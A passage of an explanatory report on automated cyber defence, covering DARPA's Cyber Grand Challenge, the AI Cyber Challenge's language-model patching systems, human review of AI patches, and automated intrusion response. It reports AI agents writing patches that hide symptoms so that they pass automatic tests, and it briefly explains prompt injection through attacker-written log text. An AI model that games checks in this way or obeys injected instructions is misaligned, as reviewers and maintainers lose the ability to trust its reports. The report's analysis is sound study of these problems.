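Every system gained points by defending the programs that rivals could break into but lost points by defending the rest. Mayhem ranked first for availability but only sixth for security, which measures how rarely rivals broke in. Xandra ranked first for security and second for availability. Team Shellphish guessed that Xandra patched only when under attack, but Xandra's loss of points on the 62 programs that rivals did not break into suggests otherwise. One round of downtime on each of those programs would have taken away 12,400 points, close to what Xandra lost, so it probably patched most of them once and slowed them very little.

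Mechanical Phish patched nearly every program. Its builders expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, but rivals exploited 24%. The builders estimate that they lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone. They calculate that Mechanical Phish would have scored 271,506 and won if it had patched a program only after finding an exploit for it.

In *the only winning move*, the security researcher fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's data to calculate that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Team Shellphish's estimate was 255,678 points, also enough for third. Both estimates assume that an unpatched system would have faced only the exploits that succeeded against at least one team during the final. Rivals might have withheld other exploits because every opponent had already patched against them, though Team Shellphish think this was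 rare, since Mayhem had left most of its programs unpatched.

Based on fuzyll's totals, even indiscriminate patching should have scored better than not patching, so the scoring rule doesn't seem to have simply punished patching. The totals imply 1,422 program-rounds (one program in play for one round), and attacks succeeded against at least one system in 259 of them. A system that fielded a perfect patch for all 82 programs before any attack would have lost 16,400 points to downtime and saved 25,900. Waiting for an attack before patching would have scored higher still.

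In tests before the final, fewer than 2% of Mechanical Phish's patches broke a program or slowed it too much, so the team stopped checking for these problems. In the final, Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 17 of 78 patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it. A timing bug also made it submit different patches for the same program in successive rounds, each causing more downtime. It made 107 submissions, second only to Galactica's 108.

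A patch could also harm unrelated programs. After Mechanical Phish patched a program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped. The system treated this as a fault in each of their patches and withdrew them all, which caused more downtime. Its score fell from 2,792 points in round 39 to 1,048 in round 40. Rubeus's score similarly fell from 2,193 points in round 25 to 744 in round 27, which TechBeacon attributes to a patch that damaged performance.

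Patching only in response to attacks was the better strategy, but a system first had to detect that it was under attack. Team Shellphish considered this strategy and gave up on it, because a crash might come from an exploit or from a harmless malformed input, and replaying the traffic often didn't show which. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed team whose system waited for signs of a break-in before patching. It then kept some patches that had reduced a program's availability to zero, apparently because the team had removed, at the last minute, the code for reacting to poor availability.

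The performance of patched programs had already decided who reached the final. In the 2015 qualifying round, the security company Trail of Bits patched 94 of 131 programs and calculated its own score as 106, enough for second place. Its official score was 21.36, which put it ninth, and only seven teams qualified. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) explains that the company thought even its worst patching method typically added 33% to processor time, but DARPA measured 76%. DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret so that teams couldn't game them. The secrecy was hard on the teams but fairly realistic, since defenders seldom know beforehand how a patch will behave on other people's machines.

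### Mayhem stalls, wins and then finishes last

About halfway through the final, Mayhem's team noticed that the machine had stopped sending network traffic, although it was meant to send at least a decoy every round. It was still drawing plenty of power, but the team couldn't look inside it. They asked DARPA for permission to reboot it, and DARPA refused. Walker reasoned that the hardware and the contest network were fine, and that a contest of full autonomy had to let an autonomous system fail.

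The team never established the cause. Their best guess is that Mayhem received data faster than it could process it and was still submitting answers for round 58 in round 60, so DARPA's system rejected them. Mayhem captured its last flag (the contest's term for a successful attack) in round 49. From round 71 to round 94, its score exactly matches that of fuzyll's imaginary do-nothing system.

Mayhem won by 8,006 points even though it stalled during the contest. It had already built up a large lead, and it fielded no bad patches while it was stalled. Rebert told Vamosi that being down "was actually, a pretty good strategy" because so few exploits were in play. TechBeacon speculated at the time that Mayhem had weighed the risks and chosen to stay silent, but the team said it had broken down.

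The next day, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, against 14 human teams. Walker had predicted that any finish but last "would be shocking", according to DARPA (2016). Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, 1,321 behind the team above it. It had, however, been ahead of some teams for two of the three days. The winners, Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning, scored 113,555.

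The comparison was not entirely fair. DEF CON used a dozen or fewer programs, all hard, whereas the machines' own final had included many easier ones. DEF CON's organizers had also rebuilt the contest software from a specification and accidentally swapped the sender and recipient in the traffic records. A person who saw their team's attack on Mayhem recorded as an attack from Mayhem could guess what had happened, but Mayhem could not. Rebert recounts in Vamosi's follow-up episode that he spent a night of the contest fixing the problem.

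Mayhem beat the winning human team on at least one flaw, which let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place. The team thought the flaw would be too awkward to exploit, but Mayhem built a working exploit in several stages. Some teams also copied Mayhem's patches, partly because they trusted them not to contain a hidden back door.

Shellphish qualified for DEF CON as a human team, brought Mechanical Phish along to help, and finished tenth. The system used the human players' interactions with the programs as starting points for its own search. This approach produced more than half of the flaws the combined team found.

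### A contest with no bystanders

The final had no real users. Downtime carried the same penalty for every program, whereas a real defender may be able to restart a test server at noon but not a turbine controller. Every program was also certain to contain a flaw, so no system could mistake a sound program for a flawed one. Software that patches or filters a real network also encounters sound programs and harmless traffic that looks hostile. Most finalists used no network filters because they couldn't predict the slowdown.

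The rules also set no penalty for failed attacks. Systems could launch up to ten attacks per round against each rival program, and some sent attacks with almost no chance of success. One team's exploits left an endless loop running on the victim's processor, which could slow down the victim's other programs. Xandra's team reserved 80% of its computing power for offense and 10% for defense. None of this would be acceptable from software guarding a hospital, but it was harmless in the contest because every target was a known opponent who had agreed to take part and because, as GrammaTech points out in *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, the contest's simplified operating system would have made the machines useless outside it.

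Mechanical Phish's patches contained an instruction that froze a common analysis tool, to stop rivals from studying the patches. The instruction also froze the organizers' display of the game for the audience, which used the same tool.

The programs were also tiny. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubt that their patching method would work on large, complex software, where code and data are harder to tell apart in a binary. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software.

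The contest is also weak evidence that defensive software has no time to wait for a person. The software searched programs for flaws and rewrote them far faster than people could have, but a round lasted five minutes, and a submitted patch went live two rounds later. A person watching could have seen Mechanical Phish's scores falling after round 39 and told it to leave the other patches alone, but the rules didn't allow people to intervene.

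## What did the AI Cyber Challenge show?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, was DARPA's second contest for cyber reasoning systems. The finalists used large language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source software. In the August 2025 final, seven systems together patched 43 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted.

The organizers judged those patches with automatic tests, which can miss serious mistakes. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, had two simpler AI agents patch the same flaws. Human reviewers rejected more than a third of the patches that had passed every test. The researchers included contest organizers and competitors, so they knew the data well but were partly assessing their own work.

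### The rules

The final ran for about 143 hours, during which nobody could intervene in the systems. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits. The organizers set 53 challenges, 48 of which counted. They came from 24 projects written in C or Java, ranging from the photo library libexif, with 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyzer Wireshark, with 4.9 million. Most of the planted flaws were handmade imitations of old ones, because a language model might have memorized the fix for a published flaw.

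In a full scan, a system had 12 hours to search a whole program. In a delta scan, it had six hours to examine a recent change to one. Points came from four kinds of work:

- A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points.
- A patch earned up to 6 points. It had to stop the known proofs for its flaw, including those from rival teams, and the program still had to pass its functional tests.
- A correct verdict on an alert from a code-scanning tool earned up to 1 point. Some alerts were false positives.
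- Correctly linking the proof, patch and alert for the same flaw earned up to 7 points. A wrong link lost points.

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value as time passed:

points = full value × (0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × total time))

A patch submitted at the deadline earned half the maximum points. In a full scan, each extra hour of checking reduced a patch's score by only a quarter of a point out of six, so teams had little reason to rush.

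The organizers then multiplied a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, while one with 50% lost 6% and one with 40% lost 13%. The organizers wanted to discourage spam but leave room for experiments. People who maintain open-source projects would probably be less forgiving if half the patches they received were bad.

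### How the systems combined language models and fuzzing

Zhang and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf fuzzer by itself on the contest software, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, partly because the Java programs often expected structured input such as XML, and random changes tend to break the structure.

A language model can read the code that processes the input and work out what a valid input looks like. Most teams had a model write short Python scripts that generated valid inputs, which the fuzzer then altered. If the fuzzer got stuck at a check, a model could read the check and write an input that passed it, much as symbolic execution did for Mayhem in 2016. Five teams also had models pick out suspicious code and try to trigger a flaw there directly. They passed the failed attempts to the fuzzer, since a near miss may need only a small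 change to trigger the flaw.

With these methods, the seven systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Fifteen of these were in delta scans, in which the recent change indicated roughly where the model should look. One flaw, in the PDF library PDFBox, was reachable only through correctly compressed data, which random changes would usually corrupt.

The three prizewinners gave their models different amounts of freedom.

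Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with Atlantis, which combined several independent systems so that a failure in one wouldn't stop the others. One bug finder for C heavily modified the target's build to guide its fuzzer, while another left the build alone and relied more on language models. Several patching agents with different designs worked on each flaw until one produced a valid patch. Team Atlanta chose not to submit patches without a proof of vulnerability, because rerunning the proof was the main way to tell whether a patch worked. The team admits that this test is imperfect, since a patch that makes a Java program catch and ignore every error will stop the crash but leave the flaw in place.

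Trail of Bits, which had narrowly missed the 2016 final, came second with Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used models only where ordinary tools fell short. They also avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed a cheaper model could handle a small enough step. Separate agents diagnosed a flaw, wrote the patch and criticized failed attempts. According to Trail of Bits (2025), Buttercup made over 100,000 model requests and wrote the longest patch of the contest, at more than 300 lines.

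Theori's RoboDuck gave its models the most freedom. Agents read the code and listed suspected bugs, and the rest of the system worked from that list. RoboDuck could submit a patch for a flaw it had never managed to trigger, but only after waiting at least 45 minutes and only if its earlier patches had gone well. Team Atlanta credits it with three correct patches of this kind.

RoboDuck also had more inaccurate submissions than its closest rivals. Before the accuracy penalty, it led Buttercup by about 227 points to 220. The 16.3-point penalty dropped it to third place, which paid $1.5 million less than second.

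| System | Score | Patches counted | Accurate patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% | $39,800 |
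| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta attributes Theori's low accuracy to patching without proofs. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, probably from agents that worked in parallel and didn't remove duplicates. Their explanation fits the numbers better, because about 43 of RoboDuck's patches were inaccurate and Theori had limited how many patches without proofs it could submit. The accuracy column also doesn't measure only bad code, since the organizers counted a working patch as inaccurate if it was redundant.

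Reliability mattered at least as much as technique. Buttercup showed no activity after the third of the final's seven phases, and RoboDuck none after the fourth. Atlantis built most of its lead after both had stopped. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw and then crashed. A bug in BugBuster's submission code blocked many of its patches. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

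Atlantis also came close to failing. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta noticed a line of code that skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path. In the team's last test, the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project, so the line could have stopped Atlantis from patching anything. Outside a contest, an operator could have restarted a stalled system or corrected such a line in minutes.

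### How many flaws did they find and fix?

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the same result. At the award ceremony, it announced that the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reported. Those percentages were based on 70 planted flaws, but the organizers later found that there had been only 63, the figure Zhang and colleagues also give. The systems had found 54 and patched 43, so the rates rose to 86% and 68%.

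The 68% patching rate is a share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) in one place describes it as a share of the flaws identified. The systems patched 43 of the 54 flaws identified, which is 80%. At the semifinal a year earlier, the rates DARPA reported were 37% for finding flaws and 25% for patching them.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, all for Java programs according to CyberScoop. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws and 12 patches. They don't explain the difference, though a later analysis may have separated crashes that DARPA had treated as one flaw. In their list, 14 of the 15 Java flaws used up a program's memory or call stack, which usually crashes the program but doesn't let an attacker take it over.

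DARPA reports that systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They seem to have taken longer in Zhang and colleagues' data, where patches arrived on average 24% of the way through the time allowed, which is 86 minutes in a delta scan and nearly three hours in a full scan. DARPA may have measured from a later point, such as when a system found the flaw.

The average cost of about $152 per "competition task" is also hard to interpret, because DARPA doesn't define a task. The seven teams spent about $355,000 in total, or roughly $1,000 per team for each challenge that counted. Trail of Bits spent about $2,100 for each of its 19 successful patches, which is still cheap if the patch is right.

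### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

To find out how often a passing patch was wrong, Zhang and colleagues tested two agents outside the contest, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent Claude Code and a simple security-patching agent called MultiRetrieval. Both had an easier job than the finalists because the researchers gave them a working proof for every planted flaw. Automatic checks rebuilt each patched program, reran the proof and ran the functional tests. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed.

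Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 of the 63 flaws, but the reviewers rejected its fixes for 20 of those 53 (38%). MultiRetrieval's patches passed the checks for 57 flaws, and the reviewers rejected its fixes for 26 of them (46%). If only the automatic checks had counted, either agent would have appeared to fix more flaws than all seven finalists combined.

Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom. To stop an infinite loop, for example, an agent would cap the number of repetitions without fixing the faulty logic. Other patches blocked only one way of reaching the flaw, or stopped the crash by changing what the program did. A patch for the image library libavif gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors. Another patch introduced a memory leak. In Wireshark, patches relied on a packet's stated length, which an attacker can falsify.

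Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models are much stronger. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on the security benchmark SEC-bench Pro, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). The share of bad patches has probably fallen, but a benchmark score doesn't measure how many passing patches a careful reviewer would reject.

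Zhang and colleagues believe that most finalists made such mistakes less often than the two agents. They base this on the accuracy rates in the table, which come from the contest's automatic checks. Those checks were stricter, since a patch had to withstand proofs from every team, but they didn't establish that a patch was correct in every respect. The paper lists fuller checks of correctness as something for future contests to add. The finalists therefore probably fixed at most the 43 flaws counted as patched.

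The more accurate systems tested each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program or used a model to critique the work. Artiphishell fuzzed every patched program for five minutes, and all of its counted patches were accurate, though there were only 11. In a full scan, those five minutes lowered the score for each patch by about 0.02 points.

Checking by hand was much more expensive. The two agents' patches cost $341 in model fees, and reviewing them took two person-weeks.

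To make the systems practical to deploy, Zhang and colleagues recommend cheaper versions that run on one machine, standard interfaces, and a clear path from finding a bug to submitting a patch. They also suggest combining several systems and involving open-source communities in the planning from the start. They see reliable integration as the main bottleneck but also call patch accuracy an open challenge.

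### A maintainer still has time to look

The finalists worked on copies of source code, with no attacker present, and proposed changes to that code. A change would protect people only after a maintainer accepted it and released a new version, and users installed that version. The contest therefore did not test the defense of a live network, such as blocking traffic or isolating a hacked machine.

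It also doesn't meet the first condition for a point-defense exception, which is that a person has no time to approve each action. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, said at the award ceremony that patching a flaw takes 491 days on average in health care and 60 to 90 days in most other industries. A full day of human review would add 0.2% to the 491 days.

Installing a patch becomes more urgent once it is public, because attackers can study it to learn what it fixes. Google has reported that an AI framework turned patches into exploits with no human in the loop (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). But a maintainer's review usually happens before publication, when it delays the fix but doesn't give attackers a patch to study.

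### Have people stopped reviewing AI patches?

All seven teams published their code after the final, and DARPA and its health counterpart ARPA-H offered $1.4 million to help deploy the systems in critical infrastructure. Adoption was slow. In March 2026, Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams" because they depended on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer existed. Atlantis also needed more than 20 virtual machines. Some teams, however, had released versions for ordinary computers, and Trail of Bits says that Buttercup runs on a laptop.

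Chin and colleagues adapted Atlantis's bug finders to run on a single machine and tried them on eight open-source projects, with $50 of model credits for each run. They found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. The system also wrote and tested patches automatically, but the researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to the maintainers. Maintainers had fixed three of the bugs by the time the researchers wrote the paper.

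Google announced its patching agent CodeMender in October 2025. Its contributors include Alex Rebert, who led the Mayhem team in 2016. CodeMender uses a debugger, fuzzing and a second model that looks for unintended changes. It can also rewrite code to rule out a whole class of flaws, for example by adding checks that stop a program from writing outside its allotted memory. Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that open-source projects had received 72 of its fixes in six months, and that human researchers reviewed every patch before submission.

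In July 2026, Google began offering CodeMender to businesses as a preview. It delivers tested fixes as proposed code changes for review (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*). A customer could presumably approve the changes without reading them. Google also plans to let an agent from its security company Wiz direct the repairs.

So far, though, Google has been adding human checks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*, reports that CodeMender was still in preview in November, when Google introduced human checks on writing local files and running commands. The defense company Thales, an early user, told Google that it keeps flaw-fixing under human oversight.

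OpenAI also uses human reviewers in a program it started with Trail of Bits in June 2026 to help open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that security engineers review the AI's findings first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* adds that OpenAI's researchers verify patches with maintainers before submission. The first 19 projects included Python, Go and the file-transfer tool curl. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 37 merged patches, though some added tests or features rather than fixing flaws.

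By August, OpenAI had listed 858 issues across 41 projects in its wider security effort. It had produced 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. The remaining 120 were not necessarily rejected, since some may have been waiting for review. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, in November.

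The strongest argument for dropping human review is the number of flaws AI now finds. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its model Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. By late May, the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to an Anthropic update quoted in *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026). Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, according to the company's dashboard, quoted on the security site Openwall (2026).

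Anthropic said the bottleneck was the human capacity to sort reports and to write and install patches. An excerpt on longform.social shows that some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details.

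Schneier is right that outsiders couldn't check the numbers. But the low count is less strange given that the project was less than two months old and Anthropic, following industry custom, gives maintainers up to 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

Thousands of reports can overwhelm a maintainer, a little like a saturation attack overwhelms a ship's crew. Letting software accept its own patches would clear the queue, but at the error rates Zhang and colleagues measured, it would also put many bad fixes into programs that millions of people use. Waiting for a human reviewer is also less dangerous than it is in missile defense, because an unpatched flaw does damage only if an attacker finds it first, while a missile that nobody stops will probably hit the ship.

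## How does automated intrusion response work and fail?

Automated intrusion response runs on live networks, where ordinary users share machines with intruders. Companies have let software block suspicious traffic for decades, and more recently have let it disconnect whole machines and disable accounts. These systems act quickly, but when they fail, it is usually because they responded to something harmless or because an attacker deliberately provoked the response.

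### Blocking traffic

An intrusion prevention system sits in the path of network traffic and compares it with signatures, which are patterns from earlier attacks. A signature might be a string of bytes found in every exploit for a certain web server. If traffic matches, the system drops it before it reaches the server. Some systems instead learn what normal traffic looks like and block whatever departs from it. They can stop an attack that nobody has seen before, but they also block more legitimate traffic. Administrators often run a new rule in alarm-only mode first, to see what it would have blocked.

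Automatic filtering of traffic floods works on a much larger scale. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines, often a botnet, send a target more traffic than it can handle. The internet company Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million network-layer floods in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 0.44 seconds, and filtered them without human intervention. About 96% of them ended in under ten minutes. CyberInsider reported that a flood in late 2025 peaked at 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds.

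SecurityBrief UK describes how Cloudflare's filter handled a flood in May 2025. At 7.3 terabits per second, the flood was the largest on record when *Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025) reported it. Cloudflare's servers sampled the arriving packets, and a program generated many possible "fingerprints" from features the attack packets shared. It favored fingerprints that matched as much of the attack and as little legitimate traffic as possible. Once enough traffic matched a fingerprint, the program turned it into a blocking rule, which lapsed after the attack stopped. Servers also shared the fingerprint with one another. The program runs inside each data center, where it samples packets 81 times as fast as Cloudflare's older central system.

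Cloudflare argues that "autonomy is the point" because most floods end before an analyst could see the alert. The company sells the filtering, but the attack durations support its argument. The argument is weaker for the longest attacks, one of which lasted 49.7 hours. Mistakes also do fairly little harm here, because a bad fingerprint turns away some visitors until the rule lapses and nobody has to repair a machine.

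### Isolating machines and accounts

Many companies run their playbooks on tools for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), which connect security products that otherwise work separately. If an employee reports a fraudulent email, a playbook might check the link, delete copies from other mailboxes and reset the password of anyone who clicked. Some playbooks wait for an analyst's approval. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) point out in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that others isolate a machine or reinstall its software without human involvement.

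Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, part of its Defender security software, goes beyond a playbook that reacts to one alarm. Microsoft's documentation describes three stages. Defender combines signals from machines, accounts, email and online services into a single incident. It identifies which machines and accounts the attacker controls. It then acts on them, and it has several ways to do so:

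- It can contain a device, which means that other protected machines refuse to communicate with it.
- It can isolate a device, which blocks most of that machine's own network traffic but leaves its connection to the security service.
- It can disable a user's account.
- It can contain a user, which means that protected machines limit what the account can do while the account itself stays active.

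Containing a suspect device works even if it is switched off, but isolation has to be carried out by the device itself. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, by the independent blog trackr.live, notes that Defender keeps retrying for up to three days if the device is offline. A laptop switched off over the weekend could therefore lose its connection on Monday because of an alarm on Friday.

A Microsoft case study gives a timeline for an attack on the direct-selling company QNET. An employee had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code. Microsoft Defender raised its first serious alarms at 9:23:20, selected isolation as the response at 9:25:02, and had isolated the machine by 9:25:28. Selecting the response took 102 of those 128 seconds.

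Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal passwords and establish lasting access. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells the product, and its case study gives inconsistent times for the opening of the file, between 8:30 and 9:22 in one part and about 9:23 in another. If the earlier time is right, the attacker may have had most of an hour before the 128 seconds began, and faster isolation would not have shortened that period.

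As a further argument for automation, Microsoft says that security teams leave 42% of alerts uninvestigated because they lack the capacity. It also says it keeps its confidence in containment actions at 99% or higher, using production data. It tests new detectors in audit mode, introduces them gradually and lets customers undo every automatic action.

Microsoft uses "confidence" to mean precision, the share of detections that are real attacks. A precision of 99% means about one false detection in a hundred. That figure doesn't show how many attacks the software misses, how much harm false detections do, or whether precision is as high for a customer with unusual software.

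### Language-model agents

Microsoft's detectors include small language models that help classify activity. A language-model agent, by contrast, receives an alert, decides which logs to search, reads the results and chooses an action available through the tools its owner has connected to it. Nobody has to write a playbook for each situation. Microsoft wants such agents to take over routine investigation and response so that people can look for hidden threats and plan.

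An agent that reads logs also reads text the attacker wrote, such as an email subject, a file name or a web request. An attacker can put instructions for the model in this text, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions don't affect a playbook that only checks whether someone logged in from two continents, but an agent might follow them. Its owner can reduce the danger by giving it fewer tools, but without the ability to disable an account, the agent can't stop an attacker who is using one.

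### Research agents and their simulators

The NATO research group behind the drone scenario that Haataja describes also published a general design for a defensive agent. The 2019 version, by Alexander Kott, Paul Théron and colleagues, gives the agent five functions. It senses its surroundings and identifies the system's state, plans and selects an action, carries it out, cooperates with other agents if it can reach them, and learns from the results. The agent must also hide, because malware may try to find and disable it.

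When the agent is cut off from people, as in the drone scenario, it may have to delete or quarantine software by itself. The designers acknowledge that it could do unintended harm, and they think a military user has to weigh that risk against what the enemy would do if the agent did not act. The design is a blueprint, so it can't show how good an agent's choices would be.

Researchers mostly use simulators to study automated intrusion response. Their main method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score and shifts toward actions that scored well. This takes thousands of attacks, which nobody wants to stage on a working network.

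The best-known simulator is CybORG, used in a series of public contests called the CAGE challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes training a "blue" agent to defend a network against scripted "red" attackers. The network in the first two challenges had 12 machines, according to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023): five user computers, three enterprise servers, an operational server and three operational hosts. The defender starts at zero and can only lose points, including ten for every step in which the attacker holds the operational server.

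*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, over 100 steps, a winning agent averaged −8.09 against an attacker that heads straight for the operational server and −4.58 against one that explores the network first. Against a third attacker, which did nothing, the agent scored zero, the best possible score.

The first challenge's winning method makes such scores less impressive. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winners trained one defender against each of the two active attackers, then trained a third piece of software to choose between those defenders. This was a sensible way to win, but a real intruder may not behave like either attacker. The winner of the second challenge, from Cardiff University, used a similar design and added decoys, according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023). The simulator for that challenge also had bugs. *CybORG++* (2024)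 reports that the simulator treated a decoy of one program as a decoy of another, so agents may have learned tactics that suited the bugs.

CAGE 4, the most recent challenge in the series, has a larger network and a team of defenders. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the defenders lose points when simulated users can't work, when services are unreachable and when the attacker completes a damaging action. Rice and colleagues reran the two defenders that researchers usually use as baselines, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They also built a harsher attacker called Wrecker.

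| Defender | Published score | Rerun of published test | Standard attacker, paired test | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −187.32 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −136.43 | −842.76 |

The published scores held up, but losses were about six times as large against Wrecker. Rice and colleagues made Wrecker by changing the odds with which the standard attacker chooses its moves, so that it takes control of machines faster, returns to machines it already controls and does damage more often. It has no new techniques and uses no AI. Any defender would suffer some of the extra loss, because the attack is more damaging. Still, the standard score alone doesn't show how large the losses can become.

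Small differences between scores mean even less. Defenders choose their actions partly at random, and two runs of the same defender on the same simulated networks differed by up to 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the official leaderboard were 4.65 points apart. When the researchers retrained KEEP three times, the results ranged from about −190 to −317.

The simulator also deducts one point whenever a defender orders a machine restored from a clean copy, a rule missing from the published reward tables. It deducts the point even if it discards the order because the defender is still busy with something else. These deductions make up 41.4% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its restorations were correct, and the rest wiped machines that didn't need it. On a real network, an unnecessary restoration might erase a day of someone's work.

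Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy was trained with reinforcement learning. Given these results, companies seem to lose little so far by not using one.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are also rarer in real networks than in simulators. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's detector examines 10 million events a day, such as logins, connections and programs starting, and that 100 of them are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones.

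It produces 99 true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones, since 0.1% of 9,999,900 is 9,999.9. The chance that any given alarm is real is

99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

In 1999, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the base-rate fallacy to intrusion detection, where it means ignoring how rare attacks are. Catching more attacks barely helps, because a detector that caught all 100 would add only one true alarm. To reach 99% precision, this company would have to cut false alarms to one a day, a rate ten thousand times lower.

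Combining signals is a practical way to get closer. If the software acts only when a second detector of the same quality agrees, and the two err independently, about 98 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, for a precision of 91%. A third such detector would reduce false alarms to one every hundred days. Microsoft uses whole incidents rather than single alarms for this reason.

Detectors seldom make mistakes independently, though. A backup program reads thousands of files and sends them elsewhere, so one detector can flag it as ransomware and another as theft. The two engines that raised the alarm at QNET were reacting to the same activity on the same machine, although Microsoft describes them as independent.

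### When is it worth acting at once?

A low chance of a real attack can still justify a response if the response is cheap enough. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the damage that immediate action prevents, and *C* the cost of interrupting a legitimate system. Software that acts at once risks interrupting a legitimate system, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Software that waits risks the damage, with an expected cost of *p* × *D*. Acting at once is better if

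*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*)

The table works this out for two invented cases.

| System | *C* | *D* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $10,000 | $1 million | about 1% |
| Hospital system | $2 million | $1 million | about 67% |

Software should therefore isolate the laptop on little more than a suspicion but leave the hospital system alone unless the alarm is more than twice as likely to be real as false. By the same rule, a defender like KEEP, which is right 45.6% of the time, should restore machines only where *C* is less than about 84% of *D*.

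*D* covers only the damage done before a person would have stepped in, so it is easy to overstate. Suppose the laptop's intruder would eventually do $1 million of damage, but only $50,000 of it in the 15 minutes an analyst needs to respond. Counting only the $50,000 raises the threshold from 1% to 17%. In the Polish power plant, *D* was very large once the wiper started, but close to zero for most of the preceding months, when waiting an hour for an analyst would have changed little.

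*D* also has to be net of the cost of the interruption. Isolating a hospital system stops it from serving patients whether or not an attacker is inside. If the attack would do $1 million of damage in total and the interruption costs $2 million either way, isolation makes things worse even when the alarm is certainly real.

Applying the rule to one alarm at a time can be misleading, because the cost of each interruption rises with the number of interruptions. In the base-rate example, each alarm has a 0.98% chance of being real, just below the laptop's exact threshold of 0.99%. Isolating a laptop for every alarm would cost about $100 million a day and prevent $99 million of damage, so it nearly breaks even under the rule. But it would cut off 10,000 innocent employees every day, which could stop the company from working at all, whereas losing one laptop disrupts one person's afternoon.

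A limit on how many machines the software may isolate in an hour would help, but a fast attack could also require isolating more machines than the limit allows. The Polish plant's software could safely stop the wiper on more than 100 machines because stopping one program is much less disruptive than isolating a machine.

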